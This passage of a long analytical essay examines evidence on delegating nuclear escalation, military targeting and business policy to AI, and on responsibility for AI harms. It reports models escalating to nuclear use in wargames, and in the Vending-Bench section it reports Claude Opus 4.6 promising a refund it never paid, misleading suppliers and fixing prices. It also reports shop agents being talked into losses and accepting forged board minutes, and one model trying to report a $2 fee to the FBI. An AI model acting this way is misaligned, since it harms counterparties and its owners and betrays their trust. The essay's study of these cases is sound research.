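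This result comes from one scenario on a personal website, but chance cannot explain a difference between 0 and 27 out of 32. The law of armed conflict protects civilians whatever their nationality, so an army should expect the same answer after it swaps the country names. Two models from the same company also differed, so an army can learn little about one by testing the other.

### Petrov's false alarm

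Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning center, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed a launch. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

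Supporters of human control often cite Petrov because he used knowledge that the warning system lacked. But he did not control any weapons, and his superiors might have waited for radar confirmation even if he had reported an attack. He later called his judgment a fifty-fifty guess, and another officer might have passed the alarm on.

A program could also have followed much of his reasoning. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, and the satellites raised a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. Even if they never missed a real attack, only about 1% of alarms would be real. But nobody knows the true chance of an attack, and it rises during a crisis. An enemy who learned that the program treated small attacks as false alarms could begin with a small one.

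Petrov's case is therefore good evidence against letting a single sensor trigger retaliation, but weaker evidence that people will generally judge such alarms better than software would.

### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

The best-known test of how current AI handles escalation comes from Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers in a crisis. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model did the following:

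1. It assessed the situation and its opponent.
2. It forecast the opponent's next move.
3. It announced what it intended to do.
4. It chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement.

Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 actions. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returned all forces to their starting positions. Eleven applied diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure. The other ten were nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" to attacking the enemy's capital and cities.

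Press accounts often run together nuclear signals, threats and use, which had different frequencies.

| Level reached | What it involves | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling | Alerts, deployments or demonstrations | All (by both sides in 95%) |
| Tactical use | Nuclear strikes, usually on military targets | 95% |
| Strategic threat | Threatening to destroy cities | 76% |
| Strategic nuclear war | Attacking the capital and cities | 3 of 21, only one by deliberate choice |

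The figure for tactical use may be slightly too high, because Payne counted every action at or above the level of a tactical strike, including two that threaten cities without firing a weapon.

None of the models chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting positions, which made up 6.9% of choices. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of all nuclear-level actions, but after only 18% of those at the tactical level or above. Payne's own summary, *Shall we play a game?*, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* both give the 25% figure as the response to nuclear use, although it also includes responses to nuclear signals.

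GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical level in 17% of games and lost every game against another model. With one, it reached that level in every game and won 75%. An army that had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. In one, the models read that an enemy first strike was imminent and that success "requires decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that defeat would mean the end of the country's independence. Payne acknowledges that his design cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

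### Why the games turned nuclear

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who study nuclear escalation with wargames, argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026) that games between AI models should not be treated as wargames. In their view, a wargame is a way to study human judgment under pressure, so a game without people provides data only about the models. They are not surprised that the models escalated. Published writing on nuclear strategy focuses on threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in order to deter enemies. Models learn from those texts and are trained on much less material about officials' private doubts.

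This is a strong objection to using Payne's results to predict how human leaders would behave. It matters less for delegation, where the concern is how the models themselves behave. If training has made them too ready to escalate, that is a reason not to give them authority.

A more serious concern is that the rules of the game rewarded escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Threats against cities gained much less territory unless someone had already used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see the numbers behind these rules, but they could see how territory changed after each turn, so a model that learned to escalate may have done so simply because escalation helped it win.

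Payne also included accidents, which sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with one that was one to three steps more severe. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that accidents happened 46 times and could only escalate the action. They caused two of the three all-out wars, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. The critique is right that these two wars should not count as GPT-5.2's choices. But before one of them, the model had chosen a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, so excluding the two wars does not make it look safe.

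*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) found that the models' instructions may matter most. In its game, two nuclear-armed states had a long-standing border dispute, and the AI players could write their own moves instead of picking from a menu. The players avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear.

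They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the goals or the models explain the escalation. Even if the goals explain it, the result is not very reassuring, because a government that delegated a crisis to AI would almost certainly give it an objective, and governments have objectives like "resolve the dispute on our terms."

### A more realistic war over Taiwan

In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defense think tank RUSI, researcher Leo Keay argues that abstract games like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation. He gives a model detailed scenarios, military doctrine and findings from exercises with human players. In his simulations, nuclear use usually comes when one side is about to lose the war in a region, and usually stays limited.

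*From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, a paper by Keay and Peters (2026) for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, reports simulations of a war over Taiwan in 2030 in which GPT-5.1 played both sides. Each scenario was run 100 times. In the basic scenario, the United States used nuclear weapons first in about 5% of runs and China in about 15%, and catastrophic escalation occurred in 2%. In another scenario, the United States used nuclear weapons early in the war, and the share of runs that ended in a general nuclear exchange rose to about 14%.

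A nuclear strike in one war out of five is far less frequent than Payne found, but not rare. The lower figure does not show that GPT-5.1 has better judgment than Payne's models, because GPT-5.1 controlled both sides, so neither could really deceive the other, and it followed a theory of escalation that the researchers had supplied. Keay himself wants AI to explore possible outcomes for human leaders and opposes letting it make nuclear decisions.

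### Larger tests and comparisons with people

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and the company Scale AI. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In questions about escalation, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models chose nuclear threats more often, in 8% to 22% of answers.

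These results conflict with Payne's less than they seem to. His games had about 31 decisions each, counting both sides. If each decision independently had a 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include at least one strike. Reaching 95% would take a rate of about 9% per decision. Payne's game probably pushed the models toward nuclear use, but a small risk in each decision also adds up over a long crisis.

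The models' inconsistency is at least as worrying as their aggression. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a threat or a strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea, compared with about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect real differences in doctrine rather than bias.

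The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, but *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik et al., 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four crisis simulations. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would have matched the students about as often as the models did in the second round.

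The experts Lamparth and colleagues recruited are a better standard than students, but the models in that study are old. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while the more capable GPT-4o did so for only 9, so more capable models evidently do not always behave more like experts. The simulated teams also played much the same way whether the researchers described their members as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths, which makes them a poor substitute for advisers who disagree.

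A model that agreed with human experts could still have poor judgment, since the experts could be wrong too. In these studies, the models' behavior varied between runs and with the wording and goal of the prompt, which is enough to rule out delegating decisions about escalation to them. Most of those models have since been replaced, and newer ones may do better. But Fitoussi's results with Claude Sonnet 5.5 suggest that the answers of at least some current models still depend on details that should not matter.

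### The rules on military autonomy

US policy does not require a person to approve every attack. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need.

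Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed wide disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon's policy is most permissive about automated defense, which roughly matches the difference in evidence. But its definition of autonomous weapons leaves out software that recommends targets to a person, however little time that person has to consider them.

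The military is reorganizing around these systems. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the 12th of the military's top-level combatant commands (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials had set deadlines for the next steps.

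The clearest international commitment concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now made similar statements. These statements are political, have no means of verification, and do not cover the warnings and advice that leaders receive. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) argues that AI could contribute to a nuclear war without any authority to launch, by speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information.

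No treaty in force specifically bans autonomous weapons. Parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so the states most interested in these weapons can block limits on them. Any agreement would bind only the states that joined it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

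The Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, are in a dispute over who should set limits on the military's use of Claude. According to Axios, the dispute followed the US military's use of Claude during the January 2026 raid to capture Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk.

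Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that such weapons might eventually be needed for defense. He objected to mass surveillance as a threat to civil liberties, and better models would not remove that objection. The Pentagon held that it should be able to use the models for any lawful purpose and that a supplier should not decide which military operations are acceptable.

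The courts have disagreed. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reported that the company requested a rehearing on 13 October. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

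The government's concern is valid, because an army cannot safely depend on a model that someone else could change or restrict during an operation. But it applies to any supplier that keeps control of its model, even one that permits every use. The Pentagon could address it by requiring a fixed version that runs on its own computers. The rulings also did not test Amodei's claim about reliability, which the Pentagon could do by measuring how often a particular model chooses the wrong target.

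### Evidence that could justify more delegation

The most useful evidence on automated air defense would come from running the software beside human crews, without letting it fire, in airspace full of friendly aircraft. By the rule of three, 41,000 flights without a mistaken decision to fire would still be consistent with three friendly losses in another campaign the size of the 2003 invasion. Lowering that to one would take about 123,000 flights. Other teams should try to deceive the system throughout the trial, because friendly pilots do not behave like an enemy. A battery that passed could operate at A3 within a set area, but a person would have to approve any interceptors beyond a fixed number.

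An army could test AI's targeting judgment by giving analysts and the AI the same old intelligence files, some on people whose identity it later confirmed and others on known civilians. Independent judges would then count how often each marked a civilian as a target. Some files should have nationalities swapped, and some should contain false information that an enemy might plant. The test should also measure whether analysts catch the AI's mistakes at the pace of a real campaign. Good results might justify delegating attacks on easily identified objects, such as warships far from civilian traffic, well before delegating attacks on individual people.

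No comparable test is possible for escalation. Even if a model had given sound advice in 20 real nuclear crises, more than most historians would count, a failure rate of 14% would still be plausible. Simulations can supply more cases, but Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that they can only expose failures, not show that a system is safe. He wants any AI wargame that informs policy to have a safety case that outsiders can audit.

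Simulations can still help a government decide whether a model is fit to advise. The government could check whether the model's advice stays the same when someone repeats the question, changes the country names or adds a deadline, and compare that advice with experts' answers to the same scenarios. Consistency alone would not be enough, because in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

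Forecasts made during real conflicts can test models on events they could not have seen in training. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested models this way during the conflict with Iran. The models rated the use of nuclear weapons very unlikely, but Gemini 3.1 Flash overestimated the chance that Iran would formally leave its non-proliferation commitments. Accurate forecasts would make a model a more useful adviser at A1, although predicting what others will do is a different skill from making good decisions.

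The LessWrong critique suggests letting AI veto or delay a nuclear launch but never start one. In a case like Petrov's, that could give radar time to disprove a false alarm. But an enemy who learned how to trigger the veto could block retaliation, and a government that feared this might want to strike sooner. A short delay that leaders could override would carry less of that risk and leave the decision to launch with them.

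## Whether AI can set business policy

Companies already let software make many operating decisions, such as setting prices, ordering stock and approving small loans. Policy decisions set the aims and limits for those operating decisions. They include buying another company, closing a factory, choosing how much risk to take (the company's "risk appetite") and deciding what the company is for.

Whether a decision is an operating decision or a policy decision doesn't depend on its size. A bank may lend $2 billion a year through thousands of operating decisions, while its choice of how many defaults to accept is policy, even though no money moves that day. Once the bank has chosen, it can measure how well its software picks borrowers, but it has no similar way to measure the choice itself.

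### Why policy is hard to test

Boards make few policy decisions, so it would take a long time to test whether an AI system makes them better. Suppose half of a company's acquisitions pay off, and 60% would if an AI system chose them. The company would need results from nearly 200 acquisitions to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, which would take about a century at two a year. A retailer that lets software price 1,000 products could collect that many results in a week.

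Each decision also takes years to produce a result, and by then the developer will have replaced the model several times. A deal may have paid off because interest rates fell, regardless of whether the advice was good.

When directors reject an acquisition, as when they close a factory, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. This makes an AI adviser that argues against deals especially hard to grade, because directors who follow its advice never get the evidence that would show whether it was too cautious.

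Finally, people may disagree about what counts as success. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, owns the national railway and large holdings in oil, mining and energy. Its mission is to create long-term value, but HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, part of a draft listing document for the railway, also lists a responsibility for the country's social and infrastructure development. If a locomotive built in Kazakhstan costs 10% more than an equally good import, buying it is a mistake if the aim is long-term value, but may be a success if the aim is the country's development.

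### The AI member of Samruk-Kazyna's board

On 26 September 2025, the government of Kazakhstan elected an AI system called SKAI to the board of Samruk-Kazyna, a fund it wholly owns. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) announced SKAI as an independent member with voting rights. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and can draw on the board's decisions since 2008.

On paper, the vote covers many board decisions, including approval of the fund's budget and five-year plan. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, lists further powers, such as setting the terms of large bond issues and buying or selling 10% or more of another company.

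There is no public evidence that SKAI has ever cast a deciding vote. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* says that the board decides by simple majority and that SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings after its election. It lists attendance but not votes. At most six people took part in any of those meetings, so if all six voted, SKAI could have changed the result only when they split three to three.

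How SKAI votes is also unclear. In 2025 the board held 16 of its 21 meetings by absentee ballot. Ospanov, a lawyer, asks whether another person would sign SKAI's ballot and whether the ballot would count toward a quorum. He also notes that Kazakh law allows only natural persons to be directors, which could expose the board's decisions to legal challenge. If an employee chooses the documents SKAI sees, words the question and fills in the ballot, that employee may hold much of the authority that SKAI formally has.

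At its first meeting, in October 2025, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen 75% in a year, to 721 billion tenge, and predicted they would exceed the annual plan. An analyst could have supplied the same figures, and Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) describes no vote. The same account gives 414 contracts with 516 producers for the previous year, which cannot be right unless some producers shared a contract. The mistake may be the press office's rather than SKAI's, but directors would need to catch such mistakes.

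Official descriptions of SKAI's position differ. According to Ospanov, the fund told the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists it among eight board members but not among the four independent directors. The railway's listing document calls it an additional member "on a pilot basis", and Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* describes it as a tool for making better-informed decisions.

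The last description fits the evidence best. SKAI may formally share in the board's authority, but its known work is decision support. The fund wants AI to support up to 70% of decisions within two years, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool*. "Support" could mean anything from summarizing a document to recommending a purchase.

On 1 December 2026, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev criticized the fund's boards of directors as ineffective and called for comprehensive reform. *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that the government must assess the fund's management board and the heads of its companies by 31 March 2027. Tokayev's criticism is weak evidence against SKAI, because SKAI has at most one vote among several. The assessment is unlikely to show whether SKAI has helped, because it covers the managers rather than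 SKAI.

### Advisers, observers and a possible veto

Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund with about $370 billion under management, has an AI system called MAIA on its investment committee. Kamel reported in *Mubadala to have an AI member on its investment committee in 2025* (2024) that the fund planned to add MAIA as a consultant. Waleed Al Muhairi, Mubadala's deputy chief executive, says MAIA summarizes proposals, checks valuations and presents the case against investing. In The National's *How an AI bot changed the way Mubadala invests* (2026), he said MAIA had "more than earned her keep" but gave no figures, and acknowledged that it makes mistakes.

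The fund's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, has called the system an "AI copilot" that interacts with committee members and the teams pitching to them, according to The Circuit's *Mubadala’s Khaldoon Al Mubarak touts fund’s ‘AI copilot’ at conference in Pittsburgh*. Neither executive describes it as voting, so it appears to work at A1. It can still help at that level, because people who have spent months on a deal may not look hard for reasons to drop it. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) describes a study at the Austrian company Giesswein, where AI was most useful in executive meetings for interrupting settled ways of thinking.

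Bana and Julka also report that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, appointed a program called Vital in 2014 to analyze biotechnology companies and gave it voting rights. Dmitry Kaminskiy, who ran the firm, described Vital as an observer but said the partners would not invest without its approval. If they kept to that, Vital could veto any investment, which is more power than one vote among several, although it could not make an investment on its own.

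Other companies have been more cautious. International Holding Company in Abu Dhabi gave its AI system, Aiden Insight, a non-voting observer's seat on its board in 2024. Lloyds Banking Group began using a "board bot" in April 2026 to review confidential papers, prepare agendas and check for bias. Chourasia (2026) notes in *Can a Machine Fulfil a Director's Fiduciary Duty* that the bot has no vote.

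None of these appointments shows that AI can set policy well. Only SKAI and Vital reportedly had a vote, and the organizations that appointed them have not published records that would let outsiders compare the systems' choices with those of the human voters.

### Businesses run by AI

Experiments in which AI runs a business provide better evidence, though mostly about operating decisions. In Project Vend, which began in spring 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. Its instructions, reproduced in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to make a profit, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

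Over about a month, the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. Employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes at a loss. It also gave employees a discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers, and did not accept an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15.

In the second phase, Anthropic switched to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, added software for tracking customers and suppliers, and made another AI agent chief executive. The business expanded to New York and London, and Anthropic reports that the business largely stopped having weeks when it lost money. Anthropic changed the models and the tools at around the same time, so it is hard to say which helped more.

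The improved shopkeeper was still easy to manipulate and made legal errors, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version in its newsroom, reporters persuaded it to give away goods including a PlayStation 5, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt. One reporter presented forged board minutes suspending the AI chief executive's powers, and the agents eventually accepted the minutes. A company that delegated policy to such a system would be vulnerable to anyone who could fake an instruction from its owners.

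Andon Labs also runs a simulation, Vending-Bench, in which a model manages a vending machine. Some early runs in 2025 failed after a small misunderstanding, and in one of them the model tried to report a routine $2 daily fee to the FBI. In the second version, models start with $500 and run the business for a simulated year. Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 on average in November 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, far more than either model made.

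Told to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance, Opus 4.6 made some of its money dishonestly. It promised a refund that it did not pay, misled suppliers, and agreed on prices with competitors in a version of the game with several machines. The shopkeeper of 2025 lost money by being too obliging, while Opus 4.6 followed its goal too far. Choosing the goal and its limits is a policy decision, and a more capable model makes it more important for the owner to choose well.

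In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna, a budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease. Luna started on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Gemini model, and newer models have since overtaken both. Because the shop has to pay rent, it is a more demanding test than an office refrigerator. By the end of the lease, the shop could provide thousands of results about prices and stock, but only one about whether opening it was a good idea.

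Researchers linked to the University of Cambridge ran the experiment closest to policy, which they described in *Harvard Business Review* in 2024. In their simulation of the US car industry, 344 people, mostly students but also some executives from a South Asian bank, played the chief executive. Players tried to raise their company's market value without being fired by a virtual board. The researchers then compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with the best students and executives.

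GPT-4o did better than the best human players on most measures, including profit, but the virtual board fired it sooner than it fired the best students. The model had pursued growth so aggressively that it was highly vulnerable when demand collapsed, as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic. The best executives made the same mistake. GPT-4o is now an old model, so its weakness is weak evidence about current ones. A more lasting lesson is that a company can look well run for years because nothing has yet tested how much risk it took.

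Setting policy was also easier in the simulation than it is in a real company. The scoring was fixed, players could start again, and nobody had to decide what the company owed its workers.

### Whether better models will be enough

The remaining failures may be temporary. Project Vend went from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year, and the average Vending-Bench result rose by nearly half in three months. Models have improved a great deal since then.

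In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. When a model runs a shop, developers can use each evening's bank balance to test it and train a better one. A decision to enter a new country produces no such score, so progress at running shops may not carry over to it.

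Some of the skill AI shows in business experiments will probably carry over to setting policy, since both involve reading accounts, noticing risks and estimating demand. The experiments cannot show how much, because even the car simulation scored every player by a rule fixed in advance. Better models also would not fix the shortage of evidence, so a model could become excellent at choosing acquisitions long before anyone could prove it.

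Directors have the same problem, as few of them make enough acquisitions to show that they have more skill than luck. It would be unfair to hold AI to a standard that few directors meet. But if hundreds of boards followed the same model, they could all make the same mistake at once, which is a good reason for boards to begin by delegating the parts of a policy decision that they can check.

### One acquisition, part by part

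Suppose a supermarket chain can pay $200 million for a smaller rival that has 40 shops and earns $16 million a year. An AI system forecasts that combining the two companies would save $6 million a year if the buyer closed eight shops and cut 240 jobs, or $3 million a year if it kept all the shops open.

If profits stay level, the rival is worth its yearly profit divided by the return the buyer requires. A buyer that considers the deal risky, or is less willing to take risks, will require a higher return.

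| | Value at a 9% return | At 10% | At 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close eight shops ($22 million a year) | $244 million | $220 million | $183 million |
| Keep every shop ($19 million a year) | $211 million | $190 million | $158 million |

At a 9% discount rate, the deal is worth more than its price whether or not the company closes the eight shops. At 10% it is worth more only if the company is willing to close them, and at 12% it is not worth the price in either case. The forecast is the same in all six cases, so even a perfect forecaster could not tell the directors whether to buy. The directors have to decide how much risk to take and what they owe the 240 workers.

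Much of the other work is suitable for AI, with varying amounts of human control.

| Part of the decision | Role for AI | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding companies to buy | Searches and draws up a shortlist (A3) | See whether it finds suitable companies that staff already know about |
| Reading 2,000 contracts | Reads them all and flags problems (A1) | Lawyers reread a random sample, plus some contracts with planted problems |
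| Forecasting profits and savings | Advises (A1) | Test it on past deals too recent for its training, then compare its forecast with the accounts |
| Choosing the required return and deciding on closures | Sets out the case for each option (A1) | Directors can check the facts, but no test can settle the choice |
| Negotiating the price | Drafts offers (A2) | A person approves each one, and software blocks any offer above the limit |
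| Approving the purchase | None beyond the advice above | Directors record their reasons and compare them with the results |
| Setting prices in the new shops | Acts within limits (A3) | Compare randomly chosen shops with and without it |

Spot checks can miss problems even in the easier parts. If lawyers reread 100 random contracts and find that the AI missed nothing, then by the rule of three it could still have missed a problem in up to 3% of the 2,000 contracts, or 60 of them. One of those could be a lease that lets the landlord end it when the shop changes owner. The lawyers should therefore read every lease on the most valuable shops themselves.

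The negotiation needs tighter control than its difficulty alone would require, because the seller profits by misleading the buyer. An AI agent that gives in to a seller's bankers could lose millions, compared with the few dollars it might lose by giving in to a customer over a tungsten cube.

The directors' control also depends on how the AI presents the choice. If it reported only that the deal was worth $220 million, it would already have assumed a 10% return and the closure of eight shops. The directors should ask for the whole table and the assumptions behind it.

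### A record that would change minds

No single company makes enough acquisitions to test an AI adviser, but a group of companies could pool theirs. For every serious proposal, the AI and the directors would each record a recommendation and a few forecasts, such as sales after one year and savings after three, before either had access to the other's. An outside body would hold the records, note the model version, and publish the results for all proposals, including the rejected ones.

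Forecasts would give the earliest evidence because they can be checked within a few years. Recommendations would take longer to judge, and only those on which the AI and the directors disagreed would show which was the better adviser. It takes 194 disagreements to tell an adviser that is right 60% of the time from one that does no better than a coin toss. If the AI and the directors agreed on 80% of proposals, that would require about 970 proposals. A hundred companies with four proposals a year each would need about two and a half years to collect that many, and several more to learn how they turned out.

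A company that rejects a deal would still not learn how it would have turned out. Investment funds could get around this more easily than most companies because they can take small stakes. A fund like Mubadala could invest a small part of its money in a random selection of the deals on which MAIA's recommendation differed from the committee's. It would then learn whether the deals MAIA recommended against did badly and whether the ones it recommended did well.

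Samruk-Kazyna could start, at almost no cost, by publishing how SKAI voted on each question, whether the other directors saw its position before voting, and who prepared its ballot. A year of unanimous votes would suggest its seat is mostly symbolic. A few well-reasoned dissents that later proved right would not justify delegation, but they would be more evidence than any board has published so far.

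If AI advisers won clearly more than half of the disagreements, across several industries and at least one economic downturn, skeptics would have good reason to let them decide smaller acquisitions within a budget and a required return that directors set. If newer models kept earning more in simulated shops but did no better than chance on the disagreements, the gap Kapoor and his co-authors describe would be the likelier explanation, and boards should keep AI at A1 for policy.

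## Who answers when an AI decision causes harm

Even a well-tested AI system will sometimes cause harm. A patient hurt by a wrong prescription may want an explanation, compensation, a change that protects the next patient, and punishment for whoever was at fault. Different people can provide these, and it is often hardest to find someone who deserves punishment.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines could cause harm for which nobody is fairly to blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

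1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently.
2. An ordinary machine comes with a manual that describes what it will do. The operator therefore answers for how they use it, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't work as described.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it operates, so neither of them can predict what it will do in a particular case.
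4. Neither had enough control, so it would be unfair to hold either responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a system that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. Its programmers made it lean toward false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse. A healthy person who gets a false diagnosis still suffers, even though the programmers chose correctly. Matthias points out that an expert cannot check every result, because the system is meant for places with no experienced pathologist.

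The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considered three candidates for blame when an autonomous weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose wrong targets, the commander did not choose the target, and the machine cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow held that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

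Most language models now in use do not learn from each case, because developers change the underlying model only in updates. Matthias's third step therefore needs amending, but his argument still holds because developers cannot predict everything a model will do.

Critics reply that control over the decision to deploy is enough to make someone responsible. A man who lets a dangerous dog run loose can't predict whom it will bite, but he is responsible for the bite. A clinic likewise knows that its software will get some renewals wrong, and it accepts that risk by using it.

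This reply works better for compensation than for blame. Suppose a clinic tested its software thoroughly and found it made half as many harmful mistakes as the doctors it replaced. The clinic was right to use the software, so blaming the clinic for one of the remaining mistakes seems unfair, though a court could still reasonably make the clinic pay. Medicine already has cases where a patient is harmed and nobody is to blame, as when a careful doctor prescribes a standard drug and the patient has a reaction nobody could have foreseen.

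Having nobody to blame for a harm is tolerable if someone still explains it and compensates the people harmed. It would be much worse if organizations delegated decisions to escape blame. They might also divide the work among so many suppliers that nobody could trace an error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that complex technology makes it harder to identify who is responsible, but good records and clear contracts can solve much of this problem.

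### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame often falls on the person nearest to the machine, who may have had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her analogy, the operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

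In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also criticized Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little to keep them alert. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

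Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, was partly at fault, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job that people do badly. A doctor who approves 200 AI recommendations in an afternoon has a similar job, and her signature would make her easy to blame if one of them harmed a patient.

### One wrong renewal

A single error in the Utah pilot can involve many people. Suppose a 68-year-old woman takes metformin for diabetes, and her kidneys are failing, which can let the drug build up to a dangerous level. Doctronic's system asks whether she has had the appropriate blood tests. She says yes, but nobody has told her that the last result was bad. The system renews the prescription for 90 days without a doctor's prior approval, as phase two of the pilot would allow, and six weeks later she is in the hospital.

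Doctronic is the obvious party to sue, since it developed the system and runs the service. Her lawyer could argue that it was careless to ask whether the tests had been done but not what they showed. Doctronic has a malpractice policy that covers the AI, and the company says this holds the system to the same legal standard as a doctor (Fortune, 2026). Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk" of problems, whether or not the AI causes them. But she could not enforce a remark to a journalist, and the policy might not cover her claim.

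In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello explains that the doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible for any problems, but that it is unclear whether an AI company would have the same responsibility. Courts have not decided, mostly because few people have brought such claims.

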